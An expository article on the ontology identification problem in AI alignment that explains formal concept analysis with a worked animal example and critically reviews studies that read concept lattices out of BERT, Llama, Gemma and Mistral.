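# Comparing a model's internal ontology with human ontologies using concept lattices

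## Ontology identification and what a comparison must test

An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations that a person, a database or a computer model uses to describe the world. A human ontology might include birds and bicycles, and the facts that a sparrow is a bird and that a wheel is part of a bicycle. A trained neural network represents its inputs as long lists of numbers, and nobody chose what the numbers stand for. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want to know how closely the two descriptions correspond. One way to find out is to put both into the same mathematical form, such as a concept lattice, and compare them. A concept lattice is an ordered structure built from a table of objects and attributes, using a branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis.

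### Ontologies in people, databases and models

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. Computer scientists borrowed the word, but they care less about what ultimately exists than about what a program has to assume exists to do its job, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Ontology and Information Systems*. One popular definition, which Gruber gave in 1993, is "a specification of a conceptualization". Different jobs call for different ontologies, so two programs can have different ontologies of drugs without either being mistaken. A program that warns of dangerous drug interactions might need very little drug chemistry, while a program that helps chemists synthesize drugs might have no concept of an interaction.

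The best-known attempt to write down an everyday human ontology is WordNet, a database of English that Miller (1995) described in *WordNet*. Its basic unit is a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning, so the word "leaf" appears in three sets: the plant organ, the sheet of paper and the hinged flap of a table. Some links between sets are is-a links, which run from a narrower concept to a broader one, as from sugar maple to maple, tree and then plant. Others are part-whole links, which can connect a whole to its components (the brim of a hat), substances (the gin in a martini) or members (a ship in a fleet). Volunteers and researchers maintain a descendant called Open English Wordnet. Its latest edition came out on 31 December 2025, after proper nouns were moved into a separate resource, and contains 107,519 synonym sets according to PyPI's *a Python library for wordnets*.

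WordNet is only a proxy for people's concepts. It covers meanings that English has words for, and Miller acknowledged that its links are too few to define a word. For example, they classify the sugar maple as a maple but don't record how it differs from other maples. However, WordNet is written down, so anyone can check what it contains.

A trained model has no such list. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, and any kinds and relations it uses arise during that process. Researchers have to infer its ontology, if that is the right word, from its internal numbers.

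### The diamond maximizer

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the ontology identification problem. Suppose people state a goal in one ontology, and an AI system has a world-model, its internal account of how things are and how they will change. The problem is to find the goal's ontology inside the world-model, which means finding which parts of the model's internal description of the world correspond to things people care about.

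The standard illustration is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, works through it in detail. The example deliberately avoids the difficulty of specifying human values. Diamond seems to have a precise definition, and its amount can be measured by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent still goes wrong, the cause is therefore not a vague goal.

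Suppose a world-model represents each atom as a token with a type number, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6. The goal then becomes a rule to count the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. This rule works as long as the world-model consists of such tokens. But then the agent learns nuclear physics and switches to a world-model of protons, neutrons and electrons, which has no type-6 tokens. The switch doesn't change the number of diamonds in the world, but the count is now zero for every future the agent could bring about, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

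Arbital also considers an agent that cannot switch because its programmers allowed it only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. When this agent sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest such universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in that imagined outer universe.

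De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already described this kind of failure, using the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a given temperature. If its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, and the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, the goal no longer refers to anything.

The obvious repair is to decide that a carbon atom was "really" a nucleus with six protons all along. People make this kind of adjustment without noticing, but Arbital offers no general formula for it. The repair can also raise questions that the original goal never settled. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

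### Why new physics is not required

The problem is less remote than the story about nuclear physics makes it sound, because only one of the two kinds of ignorance that Arbital distinguishes concerns physics. People might not know what diamond ultimately consists of, or they might know this but have no idea where to find diamond in the model's internal representation.

Ignorance about representation is likely to cause trouble much sooner. No realistic system could track the world atom by atom. It would use something like a map with several levels, on which an airplane has wings for aerodynamics and atoms only for chemistry. The levels and their units depend on what lets the system predict with little computation. A system can therefore find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without discovering anything new about them, and the change can break a goal that someone tied to the old representation.

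Even small networks can use unfamiliar units. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a network trained to add whole numbers modulo a prime, which is the arithmetic of a clock face. The network learned to treat the numbers as rotations around circles and to combine the rotations, a method from Fourier analysis, rather than to add digits and carry. Networks that learn more general multiplication tables behave similarly. Which of the available mathematical building blocks they use varies with the random starting point, so retraining on the same task can change the units.

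A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the ontology identification problem is an artifact of the toy diamond example, which makes it tempting to write a definition of diamond directly into the agent's model of the world. That strategy seems unlikely to work anyway, and a system that learned from experience what a "programmer" is could presumably use the same learning mechanism to update the concept when its physics changed. This seems a fair criticism of hand-written goals, but if a model learns a concept from data, somebody still has to check whether it learned the intended one, which requires comparing what is inside the model with what people mean.

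### What a comparison has to check

A model might not contain human concepts for a comparison to find. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have quite different internal variables, a point that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. They argue that in practice concepts converge a good deal. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain if they did not already have roughly the right candidates in mind, and today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize.

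They also prove when translation between two models is guaranteed. The models must agree in their predictions about some observations, and each must have an internal variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common. Even then, one model's variable is certain to be recoverable from the other's only if each observation alone determines it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets this condition. Any large chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, one chunk carries no further information about another. Many concepts do not meet the condition, and the theorem does not cover a model that predicts better than people do. A comparison must therefore test whether a particular human concept has a match in a particular model.

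At a minimum, such a test must check that each human concept has a **counterpart** in the model, such as something that corresponds to diamonds but not to glass. The match need not be one-to-one. In a small computer experiment, de Blanc considered an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, but it has five. He searched for maps between the two models that would let each simulate the other as closely as possible, ignoring how the positions were labeled. The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle position of the new one about equally between the two middle positions of the old one. The goal carried over correctly because it concerned only the right-hand end. A goal about the second position from the left would have become less precise, because the middle position of the new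 corridor would have partly satisfied it.

Finding something in a model that responds to diamonds is, by itself, weak evidence that the model has a counterpart of the human concept "diamond". Daniel C, a researcher discussing ontology identification in an online dialogue, points out that an observer cannot interpret a single neuron's value without knowing how the network computes and uses it. A concept is partly defined by its relations to other concepts, so a comparison should also check whether the counterparts have the same is-a relations. If the human ontology puts diamonds under minerals and sparrows under birds, the model's counterpart of "mineral" should cover its counterpart of "diamond", and likewise for birds and sparrows.

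Even that would not be enough for the diamond maximizer, whose goal depends on what diamonds are made of. A model that learned about diamonds from jewelry catalogs could tell a diamond from a ruby and classify both as gemstones, yet have no connection between diamonds and carbon atoms. Its concept of "diamond" would be classified correctly but would be useless for counting carbon bonds. The comparison therefore also has to check part-whole relations, and to do so separately, because a brim is part of a hat but not a kind of hat.

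Arbital suggests that relations like these could largely identify a concept in the model. A program could search for anything that consists of six things of one sort, near six of another and six of a third, and that shares some of its parts with four neighbors like itself in a tetrahedral arrangement. Anything that fits that description is a good candidate for carbon in diamond, so the program would not need to know in advance that diamond is, say, category number 803,844 in the model. The search could run again whenever the model changed. But someone has to understand the model's representation well enough to recognize a part or a bond in it.

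Daniel C and Alfred Harwood, another participant in the dialogue, disagree about how stable the result would be. Daniel C notes that people keep their concept of a strawberry when they learn about the particles strawberries consist of, and he wants to look for concepts that survive such changes. Harwood objects that someone who has learned modern physics has a new ontology and keeps the old one only as an approximation that is easier to use for tasks like moving chairs. Daniel C grants that both views are reasonable. For ontology identification, he prefers to look for the information that old and new theories share, since only the old theories are available at the time. On either view, a model that agrees with people today may not agree with them after further training.

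### Looking inside a model

To run any of these checks, researchers need some way to get at a model's concepts. Four terms come up throughout the literature.

An **activation** is a number that a network computes on the way from input to output. When a language model processes the words "The keys on the table", each of its layers produces a list of several thousand activations for the word "table". This list is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each activation in the list.

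An **embedding** is a list of numbers that represents one object, such as a word. The words "eagle" and "penguin" each have an embedding, which is a point in space.

An **attribute direction** is a direction in that space along which objects with some attribute score higher than objects without it. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, pairs each direction with a threshold. If the direction for "can fly" works well, "eagle" scores above the threshold and "penguin" below. Levine cautions that the network may not use a direction that works well, since the direction may only be correlated with something the network does use. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the behavior changes.

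A **sparse autoencoder** is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. On a sentence about a harbor, a feature for boats and a feature for water might be active while thousands of others stay at zero. Sparse autoencoders are used because networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In Levine's illustration, five directions lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighboring features are both active at strength 1, reading off either one gives 1.31 instead of 1.

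A search for attribute directions can miss every concept that people lack, because a person finds a direction such as "can fly" only by thinking to look for it. A sparse autoencoder does not start from a human list, but Levine asks whether it recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that only make the activations easier to describe. Mathematicians can guarantee recovery when features occur sparsely and in well-spread combinations, but features in real networks tend to occur together.

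Both methods can fill in a table of which objects have which attributes, and people can fill in a table for the same objects. A concept lattice orders all the concepts derived from such a table from specific to general, so the is-a order follows from the data rather than being drawn by hand. Part-whole relations need separate treatment. The papers that apply lattices to neural networks come from knowledge representation and from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Xiong's paper and *From Tokens to Lattices* (2025) look for lattices in language models, and *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) uses them to help train image classifiers. None of these papers claims to take the further step of using a lattice to test ontology identification.

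## From a table of objects and attributes to a concept lattice

Rudolf Wille, a mathematician in Darmstadt, founded formal concept analysis in 1982 with his paper *Restructuring Lattice Theory*, now available as Wille (2009). He worried that lattice theory, the study of certain ordered sets, was becoming isolated, and wanted to interpret it concretely enough for people outside the field to use.

The method rests on a philosophical idea that Ganter and Stumme (2003), in *Formal Concept Analysis*, trace to the Logic of Port-Royal, a seventeenth-century textbook. On this view, a concept consists of the objects that fall under it and the attributes they all share, so the objects and attributes constrain each other. For example, "has feathers" is an attribute of the concept "bird", but "can fly" is not, because penguins are birds (Willerton, *Formal Concept Analysis*).

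### The table

A **formal context** is a triple (G, M, I). G is a set of objects, M is a set of attributes, and I is the incidence relation, the set of pairs (g, m) such that object g has attribute m. The letters G and M come from the German words *Gegenstände* (objects) and *Merkmale* (attributes). A formal context is easiest to write as a table with a row for each object, a column for each attribute, and a cross wherever the object has the attribute.

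Here is a small table of the judgments a person might make about four animals, where "eggs" is short for "lays eggs":

| | flies | swims | feathers | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | | × | × |
| penguin | | × | × | × |
| bat | × | | | |
| salmon | | × | | × |

An empty cell means that the animal lacks the attribute. The method groups objects only by the attributes they have. Neither the penguin nor the salmon flies, but the method can group them on that basis only if the table has a "does not fly" column.

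Almost anything can serve as an object or an attribute, but Ganter and Stumme warn that a formal concept is much narrower than what people usually mean by a concept. For example, there is no "set of all chairs", because whether something is a chair is partly a matter of interpretation. Whoever fills in the table has to make such decisions, such as whether a hen that flutters over a fence flies, but the table shows only a cross or an empty cell.

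People also differ in their judgments. Wille's (2005) *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies* gives an example from psychology in which the objects are 48 young people and the attributes are the reasons they gave for why some goods cost more than others. Some ten- and eleven-year-olds mentioned size or beauty, while the 18- and 19-year-olds mostly mentioned production costs and supply and demand. Because no single table represents all people, a comparison with a model has to specify whose judgments it uses.

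### From rows and columns to concepts

Two **derivation operators** connect the rows and the columns. Both are written with a prime. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that every object in A has:

A′ = {m ∈ M : (g, m) ∈ I for every g ∈ A}

For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have every attribute in B:

B′ = {g ∈ G : (g, m) ∈ I for every m ∈ B}

In the animal table, {sparrow, penguin}′ is {feathers, eggs}, and {swims}′ is {penguin, salmon}. Adding objects to a set can remove shared attributes but never add any. The empty set of objects shares all four attributes because it contains no object that lacks any of them.

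Applying one operator and then the other gives the **closure** of a set. The sparrow and the salmon share only one attribute, laying eggs, and the animals that lay eggs are the sparrow, the penguin and the salmon. The closure of {sparrow, salmon} therefore also includes the penguin. Closure works the same way for attributes. Both animals that swim also lay eggs, so the closure of {swims} is {swims, eggs}. Closing a set a second time adds nothing new.

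A **formal concept** is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of objects A is its **extent** and the set of attributes B is its **intent**. For example, ({sparrow, penguin}, {feathers, eggs}) is a formal concept. The pair ({sparrow, penguin}, {feathers}) is not, because it leaves out an attribute that both birds have. If we reorder the table's rows and columns to bring a formal concept's cells together, they form a rectangle full of crosses that can't be enlarged without including an empty cell.

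Ganter and Stumme give a recipe for finding all the concepts of a small table by hand. List the extent of each single attribute, add every intersection of sets on the list until nothing new appears, and add the set of all objects. For the animals, the attributes give four extents:

- flies: {sparrow, bat}
- swims: {penguin, salmon}
- feathers: {sparrow, penguin}
- eggs: {sparrow, penguin, salmon}

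Their intersections add {sparrow}, {penguin} and the empty set. With the set of all four animals, that makes eight extents, and the derivation operator supplies the intent of each:

| Name | Extent | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| animal | sparrow, penguin, bat, salmon | (none) |
| egg-layer | sparrow, penguin, salmon | eggs |
| flier | sparrow, bat | flies |
| bird | sparrow, penguin | feathers, eggs |
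| swimmer | penguin, salmon | swims, eggs |
| sparrow | sparrow | flies, feathers, eggs |
| penguin | penguin | swims, feathers, eggs |
| (empty) | (none) | flies, swims, feathers, eggs |

The method produces only the pairs, not the names in the left-hand column. A person who looks at a pair may recognize it as "bird". The table of crosses has no column for birds, so the concept is in a sense new, but it could not have appeared without a column for feathers.

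### The order and the diagram

One concept lies below another if its extent is contained in the other's. In symbols, (A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂) when A₁ ⊆ A₂. This is equivalent to B₂ ⊆ B₁, since a more specific concept has fewer objects and more attributes. This order is the is-a relation, or subsumption. For example, a penguin is a bird, and a bird is an egg-layer. The **concept lattice** is the set of all formal concepts with this order.

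A common diagram of the lattice has a circle for each concept, with more general concepts placed higher, and a line from each concept to its nearest neighbors above. For the animals, "animal" is at the top, with lines down to "egg-layer" and "flier". "Egg-layer" has two lower neighbors, "bird" and "swimmer". Unlike in a family tree where each concept has one parent, a concept here can have several neighbors directly above it, so "sparrow" is directly below both "bird" and "flier", and "penguin" is directly below both "bird" and "swimmer". The empty concept is at the bottom, directly below "sparrow" and "penguin".

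Each name needs to appear only once in the diagram. An attribute goes on the most general concept that has it, and an object goes on the most specific concept that contains it. The label "feathers" therefore goes on "bird", and the label "bat" goes on "flier", because flying is the only attribute the bat has. An object has an attribute exactly when a path leads upward from the object's label to the attribute's label. As Ganter and Stumme note, anyone can reconstruct the original table from the labeled diagram, so turning a table into a lattice neither adds nor loses information.

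### Meet and join

Any two concepts have a **meet**, which is the most general concept below both, and a **join**, which is the most specific concept above both. The formulas are:

(A₁, B₁) ∧ (A₂, B₂) = (A₁ ∩ A₂, (B₁ ∪ B₂)″)

(A₁, B₁) ∨ (A₂, B₂) = ((A₁ ∪ A₂)″, B₁ ∩ B₂)

The meet takes the *union* of the two intents and closes it. The join takes their *intersection*, which needs no closing.

For example, to find the meet of "flier" and "egg-layer", we first take the union of their intents, {flies, eggs}. The sparrow is the only animal in the table with both attributes, and it also has feathers, so closing the union adds "feathers" and gives the concept "sparrow".

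The join of two concepts contains every object that has all the attributes they share. The join of "sparrow" and "penguin" is "bird", since the attributes they share are feathers and eggs. Unlike "or", a join can also contain objects that belong to neither concept. "Flier" and "bird" share no attributes, so their join is the top concept, "animal", which includes the salmon even though it neither flies nor has feathers.

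These rules are easy to reverse, particularly when attributes come in degrees. Xiong first defines the meet of two concepts in a language model correctly, by combining their attributes. But in the graded version, the meet gets the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute, and the join gets the higher. If every score were 0 or 1, taking the lower score would keep only the attributes that both concepts have, which is the rule for the join. The "meet" of "flier" and "egg-layer" would then have no attributes and would be "animal" rather than "sparrow".

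### Rules that hold in a table

An **implication** X → Y is the rule that every object with all the attributes in X also has all the attributes in Y. It holds in a table if X′ ⊆ Y′. In the animal table, feathers → eggs holds because every animal with feathers lays eggs, but eggs → feathers fails because the salmon lays eggs and has no feathers.

Even a small table satisfies many implications, but most of them follow from others. Three inference rules, known as Armstrong's rules, are enough to derive every consequence. Any set of attributes implies itself, adding attributes to the left-hand side of a valid implication keeps it valid, and implications can be chained together. It is therefore natural to look for a short list from which all the rest follow. Guigues and Duquenne (1986), in *Familles minimales d'implications informatives résultant d'un tableau de données binaires*, introduced a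 list of this kind that is as short as possible, now known as the **canonical basis**. For the animals it contains three rules:

- feathers → eggs
- swims → eggs
- flies + eggs → feathers

To see how the others follow, take an animal that both flies and swims. Since it swims, it lays eggs. Since it flies and lays eggs, it has feathers. So flies + swims implies all four attributes. This rule has no exceptions simply because no animal in the table both flies and swims.

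*Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019), a textbook, defines the canonical basis using **pseudo-intents**. A set P of attributes is a pseudo-intent if it is not closed and contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it. The basis has one rule for each pseudo-intent, P → P″ \ P, where P″ \ P is the set of attributes that the closure adds to P.

The definition refers to itself, but it is easy to apply if one starts with the smallest sets. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) does this for a table of geometric figures. The four animal attributes have 16 subsets, of which eight are closed, and these are the intents. Among the other eight, {feathers}, {swims} and {flies, eggs} are pseudo-intents. The set {flies, feathers} isn't closed either, but it doesn't need its own rule because it contains feathers without eggs,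 so the rule feathers → eggs already applies to it.

*Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* also describes a basis that is longer than the shortest list but sometimes more convenient, because one pass through it gives every consequence of a set of attributes, without chaining rules. For the animals, this basis has a fourth rule for things that fly and swim.

A set of attributes is an intent exactly when it obeys every rule in the basis. The basis therefore determines all the intents and the shape of the lattice, and people can check it one rule at a time. Two of the three animal rules are false in general, because dolphins swim without laying eggs, and bees fly and lay eggs without having feathers. The rules are true of the four animals chosen for the table, but neither they nor the lattice necessarily holds for other animals.

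**Attribute exploration** is a procedure for repairing this. A computer proposes implications that hold in the current table, and an expert accepts each one or supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row. If the computer proposed swims → eggs, a zoologist could add the dolphin. The lattice would gain a ninth concept, for things that swim whether or not they lay eggs. The procedure continues until the expert accepts all the remaining implications.

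### Why every table yields a lattice

An ordered set is a **lattice** if every pair of its elements has a meet and a join, and a **complete lattice** if every subset does. The concepts of any table form a complete lattice, by the **basic theorem** of formal concept analysis.

The intersection of two extents is also an extent. If one extent consists of the objects with all the attributes in B₁, and another consists of the objects with all the attributes in B₂, then the objects in both are exactly those with all the attributes in B₁ and B₂ together. In symbols, B₁′ ∩ B₂′ = (B₁ ∪ B₂)′. This is an extent because the objects that share any given set of attributes form an extent. The same argument works for any number of extents.

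The meet of a set of concepts is therefore the concept whose extent is the intersection of their extents, since any other concept below them all has its extent inside that intersection. Their join is the meet of all the concepts that lie above them. There is always at least one such concept, because the top concept contains every object. The join's extent still contains every object in the original concepts, so it is the lowest concept above them.

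This argument holds whatever the crosses stand for and whoever put them there, even if the objects don't resemble one another in any interesting way.

The second half of the theorem is the converse, that every complete lattice is the concept lattice of some table, up to a renaming of its elements. One such table has the elements of the lattice as both its rows and its columns, with a cross wherever the row element lies below or equals the column element. Ganter and Stumme answer "no" to the question of whether concept lattices have any special properties.

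### Why finding a lattice is not evidence

The concepts derived from any table of objects and attributes form a lattice, even if the table was filled in by tossing a coin. So when researchers read a table out of a trained network, for instance by testing which objects score above a threshold for each attribute, they learn nothing about the network from the fact that the table's concepts form a lattice.

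A large number of concepts in the lattice isn't a sign of anything special either. Sakurai (2021), in *On formal concepts of random formal contexts*, calculated how many concepts to expect from tables filled in at random. In his main result, coin tosses decide whether each of n items is an object or an attribute, and then whether each object has each attribute. For large enough n, the average number of concepts exceeds n^(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. The same reasoning works for small tables of fixed size. With four objects, four attributes and a fair coin for each cell, the average is about 5.9 concepts, compared with eight for the animal table.

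Other regularities can also appear in random tables. *Formal Context Generation using Dirichlet Distributions* (2018) plots the number of intents against the number of pseudo-intents for 25,000 randomly generated tables with ten attributes each, and the two numbers appear to be related. Researchers who found such a relation in a model's tables would need to compare it with random tables before concluding anything about the model.

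Xiong's paper proposes that language models encode concept lattices. In the first theorem, "Existence of Lattice Geometry", Xiong starts from directions and thresholds for a set of attributes and proves that the resulting table yields a complete lattice, no matter how confident one requires the model to be before marking a cross. The theorem is correct, but the basic theorem already guarantees this for every table, including one built from random directions in an untrained network. Any support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from Xiong's experiments, which compare the contents of the model's table with those of a reference table.

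Two lattices can have the same shape and still represent different ontologies, so a comparison also needs their labels. Suppose a model's table were identical to the human one, except that the rows for the bat and the penguin were swapped. The diagram would have the same eight circles and the same lines, but the concept with feathers and eggs would now contain the sparrow and the bat. *The Topological Structures of the Orders of Hypergraphs* (2025) distinguishes between a concept lattice that keeps its original table and a bare lattice without it, because many different tables can produce the same bare lattice.

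The table's content can count as evidence because a random table is unlikely to have the right groups of objects, shared attributes and rules. A row filled in by coin tosses satisfies all three animal rules with probability one half, because eight of the 16 possible rows satisfy them. Four such rows all satisfy the rules with probability 1 in 16, so four matching rows are only weak evidence. For twenty rows, the probability is about one in a million.

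Coin tosses are a lenient baseline, though. A table with no crosses also obeys all three rules, since it has no feathered, swimming or flying animals to break them. A model's table could therefore match the human table on every rule but lack the cross showing that a sparrow has feathers, so a comparison must also check the individual crosses.

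## Reading the table from a language model with human-chosen attributes

A model's table can be compared with a human one cell by cell if both have the same rows and columns. The simplest way to get such a table is for people to choose the objects and attributes and use the model only to decide which cells get a cross. Two papers do roughly this with language models, one using the words a model predicts and the other using its activations.

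### Filling in blanks

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab use BERT, an early language model that learned to predict missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. They write sentence patterns with two blanks, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". To fill in the table cell for tigers and swimming, they put "swim" in the second blank and record the probability BERT gives to "tiger" in the first.

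BERT computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary at the same time, so one sentence per pattern is enough for a whole column. The animal table has 354 animals and 25 behaviors, so with three patterns, 75 sentences supply all the probabilities. Going through the table one cell at a time would take 26,550 sentences. This method requires every animal's name to be a single entry in BERT's vocabulary.

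For each cell, Xiong and Staab take either the average or the highest of the probabilities from the three patterns. They then put the logarithms of these pooled probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

s(g, m) = (log p(g, m) − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

Here p(g, m) is the pooled probability for object g and attribute m, and L_min and L_max are the lowest and highest log probabilities anywhere in the table. A cell gets a cross if its score exceeds a threshold.

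Suppose the probabilities in a table range from one in 100 million to one in 100, and the threshold is 0.6. A cell with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 0.67 and gets a cross, while a cell with one in 100,000 scores 0.5 and stays empty. Then somebody adds an animal with a probability of one in 100 billion in one of its cells. This stretches the scale, so the empty cell's score rises to 0.67 and that cell gets a cross too. Adding a row can therefore change what the table records about other animals, which shouldn't happen if the crosses are meant to be facts about those animals.

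The threshold also matters. Agreement with the reference tables was best at about 0.6 on this scale, and at about 0.5 on an alternative scale that treats each cell separately. Someone exploring an unfamiliar ontology would have no reference table for tuning the threshold, although methods that keep graded scores can make the result less sensitive to it. Word frequency can also distort the table. "Dog" is probably more likely than "okapi" in almost any sentence about animals, so a common animal can get crosses just because people write about it a lot.

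### How well BERT's tables match

Xiong and Staab compare BERT's answers with three reference tables. The first lists the official languages of 165 regions, taken from the public database Wikidata. They compiled the second, on animals, by hand. The third lists 33 symptoms of 122 diseases. Crosses fill 40% of the cells in the animal table, but only 3% in the language table and 7% in the disease table. As a baseline, they ignore the sentences and measure how close BERT's embedding of the object is to its embedding of the attribute.

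One test uses the probabilities to rank the possible answers. Each ranking scores 1 if the correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the final result is the average of these scores. On languages, the standard version of BERT scored 0.84 and put the correct answer first 75% of the time, compared with 0.34 and 25% for the baseline. On animals, BERT scored only 0.21.

It's hard to tell how bad 0.21 is because the paper doesn't specify what is in the ranking. Rankings of this kind usually skip other correct answers. If BERT ranked the 25 behaviors for each animal in this way, a random order would also score about 0.21. If it ranked the 354 animals for each behavior, a random order would score about 0.03, so BERT's result would be well above chance.

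A second test asks whether an object belongs to a given concept, that is, whether it has all the concept's attributes. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true members that the method finds). With the better kind of pooling, the three sizes of BERT scored 0.70 to 0.71 on languages, compared with 0.21 to 0.23 for the baseline. On animals they scored 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.27 to 0.40. The animal scores are less impressive than they look, because putting a cross in every cell of the animal table would already give an F1 score of about 0.57 for individual behaviors.

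Ordinary BERT models failed almost completely on diseases. BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical text, scored 0.61, which suggests that a model must be trained on text about a subject before this method can recover much. The paper's claim that the method always beats the baseline is slightly too strong. When BioBERT classified animals, the baseline scored 0.632 and the two versions of the method scored 0.598 and 0.631.

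Xiong and Staab also computed a concept lattice from the language table. It contains a concept for regions where both German and French are official languages, with Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium in its extent. They present this as a latent concept that people had not defined in advance. People had not defined the combination, but they did choose the columns for German and French. Any table with those columns and at least one region with a cross in both would contain such a concept.

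The European Union, also an object in this table, shows how narrow the lattice's is-a relation can be. All three of Belgium's official languages are also official languages of the EU, so a correct table puts the EU below Belgium, as if the EU were a kind of Belgium. Belgium is actually part of the EU, but the table doesn't record that relation.

### What predictions can reveal

Xiong and Staab doubt that BERT learned concepts mainly from definitions. The word "raptor" is rare, but many sentences mention that eagles and owls hunt or fly, and Xiong and Staab argue that a model can learn the concept from sentences like these. They also consider an idealized text in which every sentence fills a pattern with a true pair of an object and an attribute, and prove that counting the pairs recovers the true table as the text grows.

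In real text, a sentence can mention an object and an attribute without saying that the object has the attribute. The counting procedure adds one whenever the two appear in the same sentence, so "Penguins cannot fly" would count as evidence that penguins fly. The proof makes it plausible that text contains enough information to reconstruct the table, but it doesn't establish that BERT's training extracts this information.

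The bigger limitation for ontology identification is that the method uses only BERT's predictions. Different internal variables could produce the same predictions, so the table might not describe BERT's internal ontology. The method also adapts poorly to the models behind today's chatbots, which predict each word only from the words before it. For those models, the blank would have to come at the end of every pattern, and not every question fits that form.

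### Attributes as half-spaces

Xiong's 2026 paper instead computes an embedding for each object from the model's internal activations. It averages the last layer's activations over the object's name and then over its synonyms. The embedding of "German shepherd", for example, is an average over four names, including "alsatian".

An attribute's direction and threshold define a flat boundary that divides the activation space into two **half-spaces**. Objects with the attribute should lie on one side and objects without it on the other. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. An eagle should lie in the overlap of "flies" and "hunts", while a dove should lie only in the "flies" half-space and a wolf only in the "hunts" half-space.

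Real embeddings don't separate perfectly, so Xiong replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability that object g has attribute m:

P(g has m) = σ(α(v_g · d_m − τ_m))

Here v_g is the object's embedding, d_m is the attribute's direction, and τ_m is the threshold. The product v_g · d_m is the object's score along the direction. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and α controls how steeply the probability rises around the threshold. An object whose score equals the threshold gets a probability of 0.5. If we required a probability of at least 0.9 for a cross, an object that scores 2 above the threshold would not get one with α = 1, because its probability is 0.88. With α = 2 its probability is 0.98, so it would get a cross.

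Once the table's crosses are filled in, the basic theorem guarantees that its concepts form a lattice. Xiong calls this step of the proof "a standard FCA result".

Xiong also shows that if the directions are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), a single shift of the whole space sets every threshold to zero. Every combination of attributes then has its own region, including "has feathers but doesn't lay eggs", though the paper does not discuss this. The half-spaces alone therefore contain no rules such as feathers → eggs. If the model has learned such a rule, the only sign of it is that no objects lie in the region that would break it.

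### Estimating the directions

To find a direction, Xiong needs examples of objects with and without the attribute. The formula is a standard one from statistics, known as linear discriminant analysis:

d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

The vector μ₊ is the average embedding of the objects that have the attribute, and μ₋ is the average for those that lack it. The matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe the spread of embeddings within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula takes the difference between the averages and shrinks it in directions where objects vary a lot within their group.

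For a two-dimensional example, suppose that flying animals average (3, 1) and other animals average (1, 0). If the combined variance is 4 along the first dimension and 0.25 along the second, the formula gives the direction (0.5, 4), ignoring λ. The averages are further apart along the first dimension, but the second gets more weight because its variance is much smaller. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average scores.

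WordNet supplies the objects for the examples and the is-a links between them, but it doesn't list attributes, so Xiong had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, choose the attributes and decide which objects have them. GPT-4o made about 2.7 million judgments across five domains. The paper treats these judgments as the ground truth and reports no human check of them.

The reference table is therefore human only in that its columns are phrases people would understand, such as "lays eggs". The experiments measure how well one language model's activations predict another language model's answers. If both models picked up the same misconception from similar text, their agreement would count as a success. This is a serious weakness in a test of whether a model categorizes things as people do, but it is easy to fix, at least for a sample of the cells.

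### Recovering the table

Xiong tested three openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The table below gives the range of F1 scores across the three, in percent. "Fitted" refers to the directions from the formula above, and "averages" to a simpler baseline that uses only group averages.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Crosses, fitted | Crosses, averages | Is-a, fitted | Is-a, averages |
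|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82–83 | 50–64 | 72–77 | 63–67 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82–83 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 61–64 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78–80 | 51–68 | 62–76 | 51–56 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 70–72 | 52–64 | 62–68 | 55–59 |
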